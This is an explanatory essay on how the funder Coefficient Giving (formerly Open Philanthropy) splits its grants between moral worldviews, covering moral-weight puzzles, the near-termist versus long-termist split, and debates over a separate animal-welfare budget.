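# How philanthropic worldviews are told apart, and why AI risk and biosecurity share a catastrophic-risk budget

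## How a large funder divides its money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic organisation that researches causes, recommends grants and advises wealthy donors on where to give. It supports malaria prevention, campaigns against cages for hens, housing reform, vaccine trials, artificial intelligence (AI) safety research and defences against engineered pandemics. People with different moral views would rank these causes very differently, and the organisation does not think it can settle which view is right. It therefore splits its money between what it calls worldviews, and tries to judge each grant by the standards of the worldview behind it. A cause's funding depends partly on how good its grants are and partly on how the organisation separates one worldview from another.

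### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, which searches for charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were launching a foundation, Good Ventures, and wanted guidance on using their fortune. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, a meeting between the couple and GiveWell led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look at any cause anywhere. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and dropped the word "Project" in 2019.

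Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. For most of its history, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) worked mainly as the foundation's "outsourced staff", according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Open Philanthropy's 2024 annual letter that the organisation recommends grants but does not ultimately control where Tuna and Moskovitz's personal money goes. He added that the couple had become more involved, so some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect their input. Tuna also chairs the organisation's board.

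The new name marks a move towards serving other donors as well. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from outside Good Ventures. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the couple's fortune had still supplied most of the $7 billion given away so far, and that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

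### What counts as a worldview

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he defined a worldview as a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour well-tested charities for the global poor, another farm animal welfare, and another reducing global catastrophic risks, which are risks of severe or irreversible harm to people worldwide.

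The definition deliberately mixes several kinds of belief. Whether a chicken's suffering matters is a moral question, whether a campaign will get hens out of cages is an empirical one, and whether a donor should act on a probability that is little more than a guess is a question of method. Karnofsky thought these kinds of belief were sometimes very hard to separate, and did not try. The definition groups beliefs by the kind of giving they lead to, so two people can share a worldview for quite different reasons.

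Karnofsky called the resulting policy "worldview diversification". It means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares. He did not recommend it to everyone, and someone giving $100,000 a year, for example, does not need it.

### One common measure, or several buckets

The obvious alternative is to score every grant on one scale and fund the best, whatever the cause. In an update of January 2018, Open Philanthropy called this the default approach. Doubts about morality enter the calculation as probabilities. Suppose a funder gives a 50% chance to the view that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance to the view that they count for nothing. The expected weight of a chicken is then

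0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%.

If helping 200 chickens counts as much as helping one person, a grant for chickens must help more than 200,000 of them to beat a grant that helps 1,000 people. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens, for example, counts as helping 1,500 people.

This stops looking moderate once costs are included. In 2016 Karnofsky compared GiveWell's estimate that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100 with a rough estimate that campaigns aimed at food companies bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. If each hen is weighted at 0.5% of a human, the hen campaigns still do 50 times as much good per dollar. If the probability that hens matter is then lowered from 50% to 10%, they do 10 times as much. A funder who thought hens probably don't matter would still give nearly all its money to hen campaigns, at least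 as long as good campaigns could use more. The long-term future raises the same problem on a larger scale, because so many people might one day live. Open Philanthropy expected that the default approach would in practice put almost all its resources behind a single worldview.

One reply is that money has diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in many causes ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the other nine. If a standard-sized budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one. Spreading ten such budgets evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting all ten into the best yields 2 × 5 = 10. Spreading does more good only while the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others, and the hen campaigns above were well past that. Karnofsky accepted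 that the argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, but he doubted that such calculations deserved that much trust and tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable.

The case for buckets therefore depends on another idea, that the worldviews may be incommensurable, with no common unit of good between them. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a plain-language version of the 2018 update, compares each bucket to a person with different values from the others. The funder first divides its capital between these imaginary people, then gives each person's share to the causes that best serve that person's goals. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current explainer, still justifies the approach mainly by incommensurability. It acknowledges that the idea is controversial, and that a funder who acts on it will fail to maximise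 impact by any single standard.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy named three leading worldviews:

- The long-termist worldview judges grants by their effect on civilisation's long-term prospects.
- The near-termist, human-centric worldview judges grants by the good they do for people within about 50 years, and gives animals effectively no moral weight.
- The near-termist, animal-inclusive worldview uses a similar time horizon, but gives most relevant birds, fish and mammals at least 1% of a human's weight.

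Two yes-or-no questions, one about animals and one about the far future, give four possible worldviews. The funder reduced these to three by merging the two long-termist ones, because it judged that both would lead to nearly the same grants.

### What was to set the size of each bucket

Open Philanthropy started with the simplest scheme, an equal share for each worldview, but called it "blunt and unprincipled" and listed several things that should change the split.

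One factor was credence, the degree of belief given to a view. The more plausible the staff found a worldview, the more money its bucket should get. The funder suggested measuring credence by the probability that a person would endorse the worldview after a long process of reflection. Nobody can observe this, so the figure had to be a matter of judgement.

Open Philanthropy also considered how much was at stake under each worldview. In its own example, worldview A has a credence of 80% and worldview B has 20%, but if B is right, its best grants are 1,000 times as good as A's best grants would be if A were right. A split by credence gives B a fifth of the money. The default approach multiplies credence by value, which puts B ahead by 200 to 0.8, or 250 to 1, and so gives B everything. Open Philanthropy expected to settle somewhere between the two but didn't say where. This compromise is awkward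 because saying that B has 1,000 times as much at stake requires comparing the two worldviews on one scale, and the buckets exist because such comparisons are in doubt. The funder acknowledged this problem in a footnote and gave it as a reason for choosing something intermediate.

Thinking of the buckets as people also suggested that they could make deals, for instance that long-termist buckets would receive more if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be higher than expected. For practical reasons that belonged to no particular worldview, the funder also wanted staff with experience in many fields, advice to offer many kinds of donors, and a track record it could check. A portfolio made up only of efforts to prevent rare catastrophes would give it few visible results to learn from.

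Under Coefficient Giving's earlier plan, interested staff would each write down how they would split the money between worldviews, perhaps in a shared spreadsheet, and discuss their differences. The funders of Good Ventures would then receive summaries of the staff's reasoning and make the final decision. Today Coefficient Giving says that it has no precise formula and that its allocations generally follow how credible it finds each worldview overall.

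### Why each bucket has its own bar

A funder also needs a rule for rejecting grants. Each grant has to be a better use of the money than the alternatives, which include saving it for later years. Staff compare each grant with the "last dollar", the least cost-effective grant they expect to make from the same budget. They fund grants that are more cost-effective than that and otherwise save the money.

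Before 2018, Open Philanthropy tried to judge all its giving against a single benchmark, and where possible it roughly compared grants with giving cash to poor people. If staff score long-termist grants by their effect on the odds of a good future for civilisation, and health grants by years of healthy life, a single benchmark requires a way to convert between the two. The bucket approach therefore gave each bucket its own benchmark, the value of the last dollar it spends, measured in that bucket's units.

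In global health and wellbeing, one of the funder's two main portfolios, the bar is measured in multiples of the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In early 2024 it was about 2,000, so each dollar spent had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to such a person, which is equivalent to buying a year of healthy life for about $50. In July 2026 the funder halved the bar to about 1,000, or $100 per healthy year, because it expected much more money and wanted to spend faster (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). A larger budget funds grants further down the list of possible grants, so its last dollar does less good. The same grant can therefore clear the bar in a well-funded bucket but not in a poorly funded one.

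The funder has not published a comparable figure for its other main portfolio, which covers AI risk and biosecurity and which it once called "Longtermism". For goals such as lowering the probability of catastrophic bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal estimates for single grants less useful, and its staff rely more on ranking and qualitative comparison. The funder raised this portfolio's bar for grants in response to the late 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to the same field.

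Within a bucket, a common bar pushes money towards wherever it does the most good. The July 2026 decision was partly meant to bring the funder's own health bar into line with GiveWell's. In theory, that pressure is absent between buckets, but practice does not always match. Berger's 2026 letter describes a habit of evening out returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", and the same passage mentions zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds.

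### The tentative figures of 2018

The 2018 update gave some early numbers.

| Purpose | Expected allocation | Tied to one worldview? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-termist buckets together | At least 50% of all available capital | Yes |
| "Straightforward charity" | About 10% of all available capital | No |
| Policy work | At least $50 million a year | No |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year | No |
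| Farm animal welfare | "Substantial", with no figure | Yes |

The rows do not add up to a whole because some are shares of all the capital the funder would ever have and others are yearly sums. One grant could also count twice, as when pandemic research served both the science programme and the long-termist goal.

Straightforward charity meant giving that plainly helps people in need, without exotic or speculative reasoning. In practice, it meant following GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky admitted he had no fully satisfying argument for it. The board members felt that giving only a trivial amount to known ways of helping the poor would be wrong, and some worried that a funder making only ambitious bets might be deceiving itself. Under 1% seemed clearly too little and over 50% clearly too much. The 10% was a floor. If giving from the other buckets did not reach it, the funder would make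 up the difference. On this basis, the funder settled on $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

These were expectations for the next one to five years, and Open Philanthropy warned that all of them could change dramatically. It also intended to spread large budget changes over several years so that specialist staff and grantees could plan. But in July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and described the increase as a one-off surge.

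The boundaries between buckets have changed, as have the amounts in them. Three of the five rows in the table belong to no single worldview. The 2018 update also allowed for buckets as narrow as one devoted to reducing pandemic risk. Scientific research was a practical allocation in 2018 but now falls under a "Scientific and Technological Progress" worldview, one of four that Coefficient Giving lists. Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decision on how much goes into each bucket, but that does not explain what determines the number of buckets or the boundaries between them. In 2018 the funder planned to consider further in the coming year, "though not settle", which disagreements deserved separate buckets.

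## What makes two worldviews separate

The 2018 update contains no explicit rule for when a disagreement deserves its own bucket. It has a list of problems with the default approach, which Open Philanthropy worked through for two disagreements, one about animals and one about the far future. It also has a short passage on why two combinations of views could share a bucket. Together these imply four criteria for treating two views as separate worldviews:

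- Philosophical incommensurability: the views value different things, and no principle fixes an exchange rate between them.
- Practical incommensurability: nobody has a fair and workable method for comparing the views, because the method is itself in dispute.
- Swamping: if the funder scored both views' grants on one scale, nearly all the money would go to one view.
- Different grants: the views favour different grants in practice.

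Open Philanthropy did not say how many of these criteria a disagreement has to meet. Its decisions suggest that a disagreement gets a separate bucket only if it leads to different grants and involves at least one kind of incommensurability. Ignoring the problem has serious consequences because of swamping.

### The exchange rate between people and chickens

With one human life as the unit, a 10% credence that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human gives the chicken an expected weight of 0.1%.

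But the funder could just as well use a chicken's life as the unit. A human is then worth 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and a huge number, say a billion, on the human-centric view. Even a small credence in the human-centric view is now enough to make the funder favor humans. The table shows this for a funder who is 90% sure of the animal-inclusive view.

| Unit | Animal-inclusive view (90%) | Human-centric view (10%) | Expected value | Chickens equal to one human |
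|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human life | Chicken = 0.01 | Chicken = almost 0 | Chicken = 0.009 | About 111 |
| One chicken life | Human = 100 | Human = 1 billion | Human = 100,000,090 | About 100 million |

The funder's beliefs are the same in both rows, yet the number of chickens that equal one human differs by a factor of about 900,000. On the 2016 estimate that hen campaigns buy 10,000 times as much life per dollar as malaria nets, the money goes to hens in the upper row and to people in the lower row. The results differ because a huge number dominates an average, while a number near zero barely affects it. The human-centric view contributes almost nothing to the average when the unit is a human, and nearly everything when the unit is a chicken.

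Open Philanthropy leaned towards the human unit. That choice implies that more value is at stake in the world if the animal-inclusive view is right, which seemed correct to Open Philanthropy. But it knew of no clear principle for preferring one unit to the other, and thought this should make a funder hesitate.

### Two envelopes and two elephants

Philosophers know a similar puzzle as the two-envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a player picks one without looking. Call the amount in it X. The other envelope is equally likely to hold half of X or twice X, so its expected value is

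½ × ½X + ½ × 2X = 1.25X.

The player should apparently switch envelopes, and then switch back. Derek Shiller, in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, finds the mistake by using actual amounts. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, a player who switches gains or loses $10, for an average gain of zero. X stood for $10 in one case and $20 in the other, so the formula added quantities in two different units.

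Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, applies the puzzle to animals. For simplicity, it uses an old estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. Someone can spare either one human or two elephants from pain, and thinks it equally likely that every individual counts the same or that individuals count in proportion to their neurons. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25. If helping the elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth either ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25, so each choice looks better than the other.

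Tomasik's answer depends on what we are uncertain about. Suppose everyone agrees that only pleasure matters and on how to measure it in a brain, but nobody has yet studied elephants closely. The human's pleasure is known to be 1, and the two elephants' combined pleasure is equally likely to be ½ or 2. The elephants' expected value is then 1.25, so switching to the human loses 0.25. The paradox disappears because all the pleasure is measured in the same unit.

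If the facts are settled but it is unclear whether neurons matter morally, there are two scoring systems, and the scale of each is arbitrary. Multiplying every score in one system by 1,000 doesn't change its rankings. But if Tomasik does this to the system that counts neurons, the average score across both systems becomes 500.5 for helping the human and 251 for helping the elephants. A similar multiplication of the other system would favour the elephants. He prefers to imagine a parliament inside one's head, whose factions bargain and split the resources, which is close to Open Philanthropy's buckets.

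Some philosophers think moral views can be compared. In *Normative Uncertainty*, a thesis the 2018 update refers readers to, MacAskill (2014) accepts that a theory's scores can be stretched or shifted without changing the theory. He still argues that people should treat moral uncertainty much as they treat factual uncertainty, and choose the option with the highest expected score. In one of his examples, a doctor has a single vial of a drug for a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks there is a 50% chance that chimpanzees count as much as humans and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. A full cure is worth 100 for any patient who counts. If she splits the drug, the man's outcome is worth 99 and each chimpanzee's is worth 50.

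Splitting scores 99 on one view and 199 on the other, an average of 149. Giving everything to either the man or the chimpanzees averages 100. This result hardly depends on the exchange rate between the views, since splitting remains best if we multiply all the scores on the human-only view by any number between 1/99 and 99. The doctor can therefore act well without knowing the rate, because she has a compromise that nearly satisfies both views. A funder choosing between malaria nets and hen campaigns has no such compromise unless returns diminish. If they don't, half the money does half the good on each side, and which cause to fund depends on the exchange rate.

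Another approach is to rescale the theories so that each one's scores are equally spread out, which removes the arbitrary unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book MacAskill co-wrote, draws on work of this kind. With only two options, however, all the money goes to the one that scores higher on the more credible view, so the budget still isn't divided.

The philosopher Gustafsson argues that people who avoid comparing theories by simply following the one they find most credible can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory they take seriously, than the opposite choices. He extends the argument to other approaches that avoid comparisons. Separate buckets also avoid them, so a funder that uses buckets may face the same kind of loss. If MacAskill is right that theories can be compared, buckets lose their main justification. Open Philanthropy called it unclear where and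 how far philosophical incommensurability applies.

### Why ordinary factual disputes don't count

Suppose a vaccine would save 10,000 lives if it worked. One staff member gives it a 30% chance and expects 3,000 lives saved, while another gives it 50% and expects 5,000. They disagree about the probability, but both are counting lives, and both would accept the result of a trial. Because they share a unit and a method, the funder can settle on one probability.

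Open Philanthropy applied this reasoning to the belief that animals aren't conscious, one possible ground for the human-centric view. In its update, it treated animal consciousness as a factual question on which no evidence justified high confidence, and said the default approach would suit that question. It accepted two other grounds for a separate bucket. One is distrust of explicit estimates of moral weight when the estimator is mostly ignorant. The other is the idea that moral standing depends on something besides consciousness, for instance that people have special obligations to other humans.

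These criteria fit awkwardly with the official definition of a worldview. Two donors might both give nothing to hens, one because she thinks hens feel nothing and the other because he thinks he owes more to his own species. They share a worldview under the definition, but under the criteria her belief should enter a calculation as a probability, while his is a reason for a separate bucket of funding.

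It is also unclear which disagreements are factual. Shiller was defending the research group Rethink Priorities' attempt to estimate how much different animals can suffer. The project assumes hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, so how much a chicken can suffer becomes a factual question, though a very hard one. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* proposes to fix the human value at 1, because people know their own pain directly. A pricked finger hurts the same amount whichever theory of the brain is true. With the human value fixed, the chicken's value can be averaged across theories without paradox.

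If the argument is right, Open Philanthropy's preference for the human unit is based on a principle, and much of the dispute over chickens belongs in the default approach. But Shiller says the argument assumes one moral theory and reliable access to our own experience. It also doesn't address the idea that we have special obligations to humans.

### When the method is in dispute

The far future is the clearest case of worldviews that are hard to compare on a common scale in practice. In Open Philanthropy's update, Karnofsky gave a chance of "easily over 10%" that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today implies. A 10% chance of a trillionfold multiplier gives an expected multiplier of 100 billion.

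A sceptic might say that speculation about the distant future has a poor record and shouldn't direct large sums of money. Even if the funder is 99% convinced, which reduces the chance from 10% to 0.1%, the expected multiple is still a billion. But this reply relies on another expected-value calculation, when the sceptic's objection was to letting such calculations decide. Open Philanthropy called this question-begging. Leaving the calculation out would also beg the question, by assuming that the sceptic is right.

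A weakness of this criterion is that anyone can shield a belief from calculation by saying that calculation is the wrong tool, and a funder can't give a bucket to everyone who does. In this case, who the sceptics were seems to have mattered. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that intelligent, reasonable people knew the arguments for each worldview and still rejected them. Such a judgement about people's credibility is hard to turn into a test.

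Method may also explain more of the split between near-termists and long-termists than values do. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed this with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). She said that near-termist staff cared about future people and had funded Target Malaria, an ambitious project to eradicate the disease, partly for the sake of people not yet born. But they resisted the chain of argument that ends with nearly all resources going to preventing extinction. In her description, the long-termist team tried to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be, and the near-termist team the best utilitarian economists.

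### When one view would absorb the budget

Even a very small credence can cause swamping. If a hen has 1% of a human's weight, credence in the animal-inclusive view must fall to 1% before malaria nets match hen campaigns. Cotra gave 10 to 30 orders of magnitude as an example of the gap in importance between the future and the present. With a gap of 10 orders of magnitude, a 1% credence still leaves the future 100 million times as important as the present.

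She added that an animal-inclusive bucket might one day do so much for animals that its next dollar would do more good if spent on people. She could not see a long-termist bucket reaching that point, because the numbers are so lopsided and the money can always be saved for a better opportunity. Swamping is therefore a stronger reason to separate long-termists from near-termists than to separate the two near-termist views.

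Open Philanthropy's worry was partly practical. Very few groups worked on animal welfare with a strong focus on results per dollar, so spending everything on animal welfare would have made its hopes of advising other donors depend on one small and unusual field.

But swamping alone doesn't make two worldviews separate. If one malaria charity saves 100 times as many lives per dollar as another, it should get the money, and nobody would propose a second bucket to protect the weaker charity. A lopsided result is worrying only when there is also reason to distrust the measure used to compare the options.

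### From four worldviews to three

The merger of the two long-termist worldviews shows how much the different-grants criterion matters. Two long-termists can disagree about the moral value of chickens as deeply as two near-termists can, and they have no better exchange rate between chicken and human welfare. If incommensurability were enough to separate worldviews, there would have been four buckets.

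Open Philanthropy judged that it could serve both long-termist views well by measuring a grant's effect on the odds that civilisation one day reaches a "highly enlightened, empowered, and robust state". Anyone who wants that outcome will want to prevent extinction first, however much moral weight they give to animals. The question of how much animals matter therefore separates the two near-termist views but not the two long-termist ones, because of the funding opportunities available to each.

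The merger relies on the word "enlightened", and on the assumption that a civilisation which flourishes by human standards will also treat other minds decently. A long-termist who doubted this might prefer to work on making the future kinder, even if that meant doing less to make it more likely. The update mentions a long-termism devoted to preventing a vast future filled with suffering, but describes it as a much narrower target than preventing extinction. That is a claim about which grants are practical, and it could change.

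A single worldview can support several causes because good grants within any one cause run short. Cotra gave this explanation for the funder's work on both AI and biosecurity.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Open Philanthropy also considered dividing its money by style of reasoning. A sequence thinker follows one chain of argument and multiplies the probabilities of its steps. A cluster thinker weighs many separate arguments and limits how much any one of them can change the conclusion. If there were a 1% chance that the future matters a trillion times more than the present, a sequence thinker would give everything to the future, while a cluster thinker would treat that chance as one strong argument among several.

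This disagreement meets the criteria fairly well. The two thinkers may value exactly the same things, so there may be no philosophical incommensurability between them. But they disagree about method, and any procedure for deciding between them would itself either follow one chain of reasoning or weigh many arguments. If the funder settled the question by multiplying probabilities, the sequence thinker would get nearly all the money. Open Philanthropy still left this division out, saying only that its best guess was that the three main worldviews raised the most serious problems.

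The different-grants criterion probably explains why sequence thinking and cluster thinking did not get their own buckets. A bucket for sequence thinking would probably fund much the same work as the long-termist bucket, and one for cluster thinking would fund a mixture close to what the funder already supported. Cotra's account of the two teams suggests that the split over the far future already included the disagreement over reasoning. Karnofsky also described his own way of weighing worldviews as probably something like cluster thinking. Because it had helped persuade him to have several buckets, it would be odd to confine it to one of them.

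### Theories of wellbeing

In 2022 the philosopher Michael Plant argued that Open Philanthropy's reasoning committed it to many more worldviews. His target was the framework it used to compare health with income inside global health and wellbeing. Any such framework, he argued, has to take a position on three philosophical questions:

- What makes a life go well: happiness, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and love?
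- Why is death bad: because of all the life it takes away, because of that life weighted by how closely a person is connected to their future self, or is it not bad for the person who dies at all?
- Is it good to add happy people to the world, or only to improve lives that will exist anyway?

Three questions with three, three and two possible answers give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Plant suggested only about four buckets, formed by combining two ways of measuring wellbeing with two views of death, and funding each bucket in proportion to the credence in it.

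Plant also gave evidence that the answers affect grants. He and his colleagues roughly estimated that preventing the death of a child under five was worth 154 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year if death is bad because of all the life it takes away, but 33 times as much if the child's connection to their future self also matters. His group, the Happier Lives Institute, also estimated that therapy for depression in poor countries raised self-reported wellbeing nine times as much per dollar as cash transfers did. Open Philanthropy's framework at the time did not give mental health a comparable place.

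Plant's sharpest point was that Open Philanthropy had been inconsistent. It had declined to average rival moral views into one number for chickens, but it did so for the badness of death at different ages when it adopted GiveWell's figures, which blend donors' opinions (60%), staff opinions (10%) and a standard count of years lost (30%).

Alexander Berger, replying for Open Philanthropy, said that a worldview, as the funder used the term, was not a set of philosophical assumptions. He argued that the bar for adding a worldview should be high, because each one makes it harder to move money to the best grants and has other practical drawbacks. He also disputed the effect on grants, because he thought most good arguments for caring only about happiness turn into arguments for helping farm animals, which the funder already did. In its own analysis, Open Philanthropy tended to find that choosing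 the wrong moral weights would reduce the good it could do by only 2–5%. Plant answered that such a small loss was plausible only if the funder had considered a narrow range of moral views.

Plant has the stronger argument if worldviews are separated by incommensurable values. Disagreement about whether happiness is the only good is at least as deep a disagreement about values as disagreement about hens. Berger has the stronger argument on swamping, because a gap of five or nine times is far smaller than one of 10,000, and on whether extra buckets would fund different grants, because much of the money would go where it already went. Open Philanthropy could therefore refuse the extra buckets without contradicting itself, but only if it treats incommensurability, its main public justification for buckets, as one of several conditions.

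### How many buckets are enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell offers a simpler rule. *The train to crazy town* (Chappell 2026) defends worldview diversification as a precaution for people who can't trust themselves to reason perfectly. When a reader asked how many inner "sub-agents" a person should keep, one per outlook, Chappell answered that he would divide them where different kinds of value conflict in principle, and would add another bucket only if a deeper principle were at stake. Causes that serve the same principle should compete within one bucket. His list of buckets differs from the funder's.

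The rule discourages creating a bucket for every new cause, and it separates worldviews directly by their principles, whereas the funder's definition uses kinds of giving. But it leaves "deeper" undefined. Plant could reasonably say that no ethical principle is deeper than the nature of wellbeing. The rule also gives no guidance for cases like the two long-termist views, where principles conflict but support the same grants, and Open Philanthropy's practice handles those better.

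The funder's own definition is looser still. Because it mixes facts, morals and method, it lets in almost any debatable belief that favours a certain kind of giving, such as "economic growth has helped people more than redistribution" or "charity begins at home". Cotra told 80,000 Hours that, in effect, a view had to be impartial and sensitive to the scale of a problem before it could compete for money, which ruled out "charity begins at home". But she could seriously imagine, at least for herself, giving economic growth a place, though she wasn't sure whether it belonged with the long-termists or the near-termists. It should have had little chance under the four criteria, because whether growth helps people more than redistribution is largely a factual question. Yet the funder's list of worldviews now includes scientific and technological progress, which is closely related.

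Open Philanthropy called both of its splits crude simplifications, noting that two people might agree about cows and disagree about chickens, or agree about chickens and disagree about fish. It still considered the splits useful because it believed that most people fell into one camp or the other, and that the camps led to radically different giving.

The 2016 estimates support treating animal welfare as a separate worldview. On those estimates, hen campaigns beat malaria nets whenever a hen counts for more than 0.01% of a human. The funder drew its line at 1%, but someone who puts the figure at 0.1% would make the same choice as someone who puts it at 50%. The line could fall anywhere in the hundredfold gap between 0.01% and 1% without changing that choice. Economic growth has no such gap, and whether it gets its own bucket depends much more on the judgement of whoever draws the line.

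## How the animal-inclusive view got its own budget

The argument for a separate animal budget began with the 2016 comparison in which Karnofsky found that hen campaigns bought 10,000 times as much life per dollar as GiveWell's top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. The figure for hens came from the funder's own estimate that the campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. Karnofsky assumed that each hen would gain two years of life that was 25% better. One dollar then buys the equivalent of

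200 × 2 × 25% = 100 years of hen life,

while bed nets need about $100 to save one year of human life.

How much good the campaigns do depends on how much a hen counts:

| Weight of a hen, with a human at 100% | Good done per dollar by hen campaigns, with bed nets at 1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |

The two causes come within a factor of two of each other only if a hen's moral weight is between 0.005% and 0.02% of a person's. Few people hold such a view, since those who take hens seriously usually give them more weight than that, and most others give them none. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true figure would fall in the "precise, narrow range" where the causes tie. A funder that uses a single measure therefore gives nearly all its money to one cause, at least until the best grants there run out.

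Karnofsky cautioned in passing that both estimates were far from reliable, and that allowing for this should shrink the gap between them, though he couldn't say by how much. If the gap shrank a hundredfold, the causes would tie at a weight of 1% instead of 0.01%.

### Why 1%, and why zero

Open Philanthropy drew the line at one per cent in 2018. In a footnote, it defined the "relevant" animals, to which the line applies, as those it saw good opportunities to help cheaply, so the definition already depends on what grants it could make.

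The 1% was not a measurement. The funder had published a long report by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser on which beings matter morally, but he wasn't comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses at how much different animals count. He gave only his probabilities that various species are conscious in a way he cared about, and ignorance was one of the main inputs to those probabilities.

The human-centric view's zero weight for animals needs more defence. Karnofsky left doubts about animal consciousness to the default approach, so the zero weight has to rest on special obligations to humans or on distrust of numerical guesses about moral weight.

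Special obligations usually come in degrees. A mother owes more to her own child than to a stranger's, but few people think she owes the stranger's child nothing. On the 2016 figures, a donor who accepts that hens suffer much as people do would have to owe humans more than 10,000 times as much as hens for bed nets to be the better choice. The impartiality test that excluded "charity begins at home" is another difficulty, because a special duty to one's own species has the same form as a special duty to one's own town but covers a much larger group.

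Distrust of the numbers is easier to defend, but it doesn't justify giving animals zero weight either. In Karnofsky's account, someone who refuses to guess at a chicken's moral weight falls back on conventional views, which support some protection for animals. California's voters, for example, passed Proposition 12, a law against cramped cages, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Letting chickens take the whole budget would go against those views. A funder that shares this objection has a good reason to keep two buckets, but a weaker one for giving animals no weight at all inside one of them.

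### Chappell's three buckets

In 2024 Richard Yetter Chappell made a similar complaint. He liked worldview diversification but thought the "human-only" near-termist bucket had no adequate philosophical foundation. It seemed to depend on whether to favour our own species and whether to care only about beings alive now, and he found neither question very uncertain. He also thought the label misdescribed what people value in global health. If closeness to common sense justifies the bucket, "near-termism" is the wrong name, because a consistent near-termist might have to put vast numbers of shrimp ahead of poor people.

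He proposed to replace the funder's three buckets with these:

- Pure suffering reduction, which would hold animal welfare.
- Reliable growth in global capacity, which would hold global health and development.
- High-impact long shots, which would hold work on the far future and on risks to humanity's survival.

A donor's worldview depends on their answers to two questions. The first is how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value. Donors who trust them a great deal will favour long shots, while those who trust them less will prefer to make people healthier and better educated and let the benefits spread. The second is how much those spreading benefits are worth. Only donors who doubt both the long shots and the spreading benefits put suffering first, and they have no reason to care which species is suffering.

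Under this scheme, some human causes would compete with animal welfare for funding. Chappell includes pain relief for fetuses during surgery, care for the dying and much care for the old, because they do little for the world's future capacity. Programmes to raise birth rates might compete with global health. Pandemic preparedness falls somewhere between the categories of reliable growth and long shots.

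Chappell called the proposal radical in theory and conservative in practice. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed that it was conservative in practice. He argued that a fund that really aimed at capacity would choose people by how much they could later contribute, and so would probably stop helping the very poorest. Since saving infants and raising fertility both add people, it would either give infant mortality less priority or start paying for higher fertility. It would also spend more on schooling. Shah thought these changes amounted to ending global health work and starting something else.

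Chappell replied that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that the savings probably outweigh any difference in what people go on to contribute. He added that preventing infant deaths is itself a very cheap way to add capacity. He did not object to more schooling, or to support for parents if somebody found a cheap programme that worked.

Chappell's answer on cost is plausible for bed nets today, but it makes their funding depend on a comparison nobody has made. Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants counts years of healthy life and gains in income, but not what a surviving child later adds to the world, which Chappell's bucket is meant to increase. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that many donors simply value saving a human life and treat later benefits as a bonus. None of the three buckets is based on that motive. Chappell's argument for the human budget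 is better than the funder's, but it supports a somewhat different budget.

### The case for moving most of the money

If the human-centric view is as weak as Chappell thinks, the funder could shift money from people to animals. Simnegar (2023), in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, argued for doing so over several years, until animals received a majority of near-termist funding. By Simnegar's count, animals had been getting an average of 17% of that funding each year.

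The argument used research that Open Philanthropy had funded. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study moral weights, partly to help Open Philanthropy set priorities between causes. Rethink's team of eleven, which included philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists and a veterinarian, estimated each species' "welfare range", the difference between the best and the worst that an animal can feel, relative to a human's. Simnegar concluded from this work that an injury probably hurts a chicken about a third as much as a similar injury hurts a person. With weights like these, the average cage-free campaign came out around 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Simnegar allowed that the next campaign might be only a tenth as cost-effective as the average one, which would still make it around 100 times as cost-effective as those charities.

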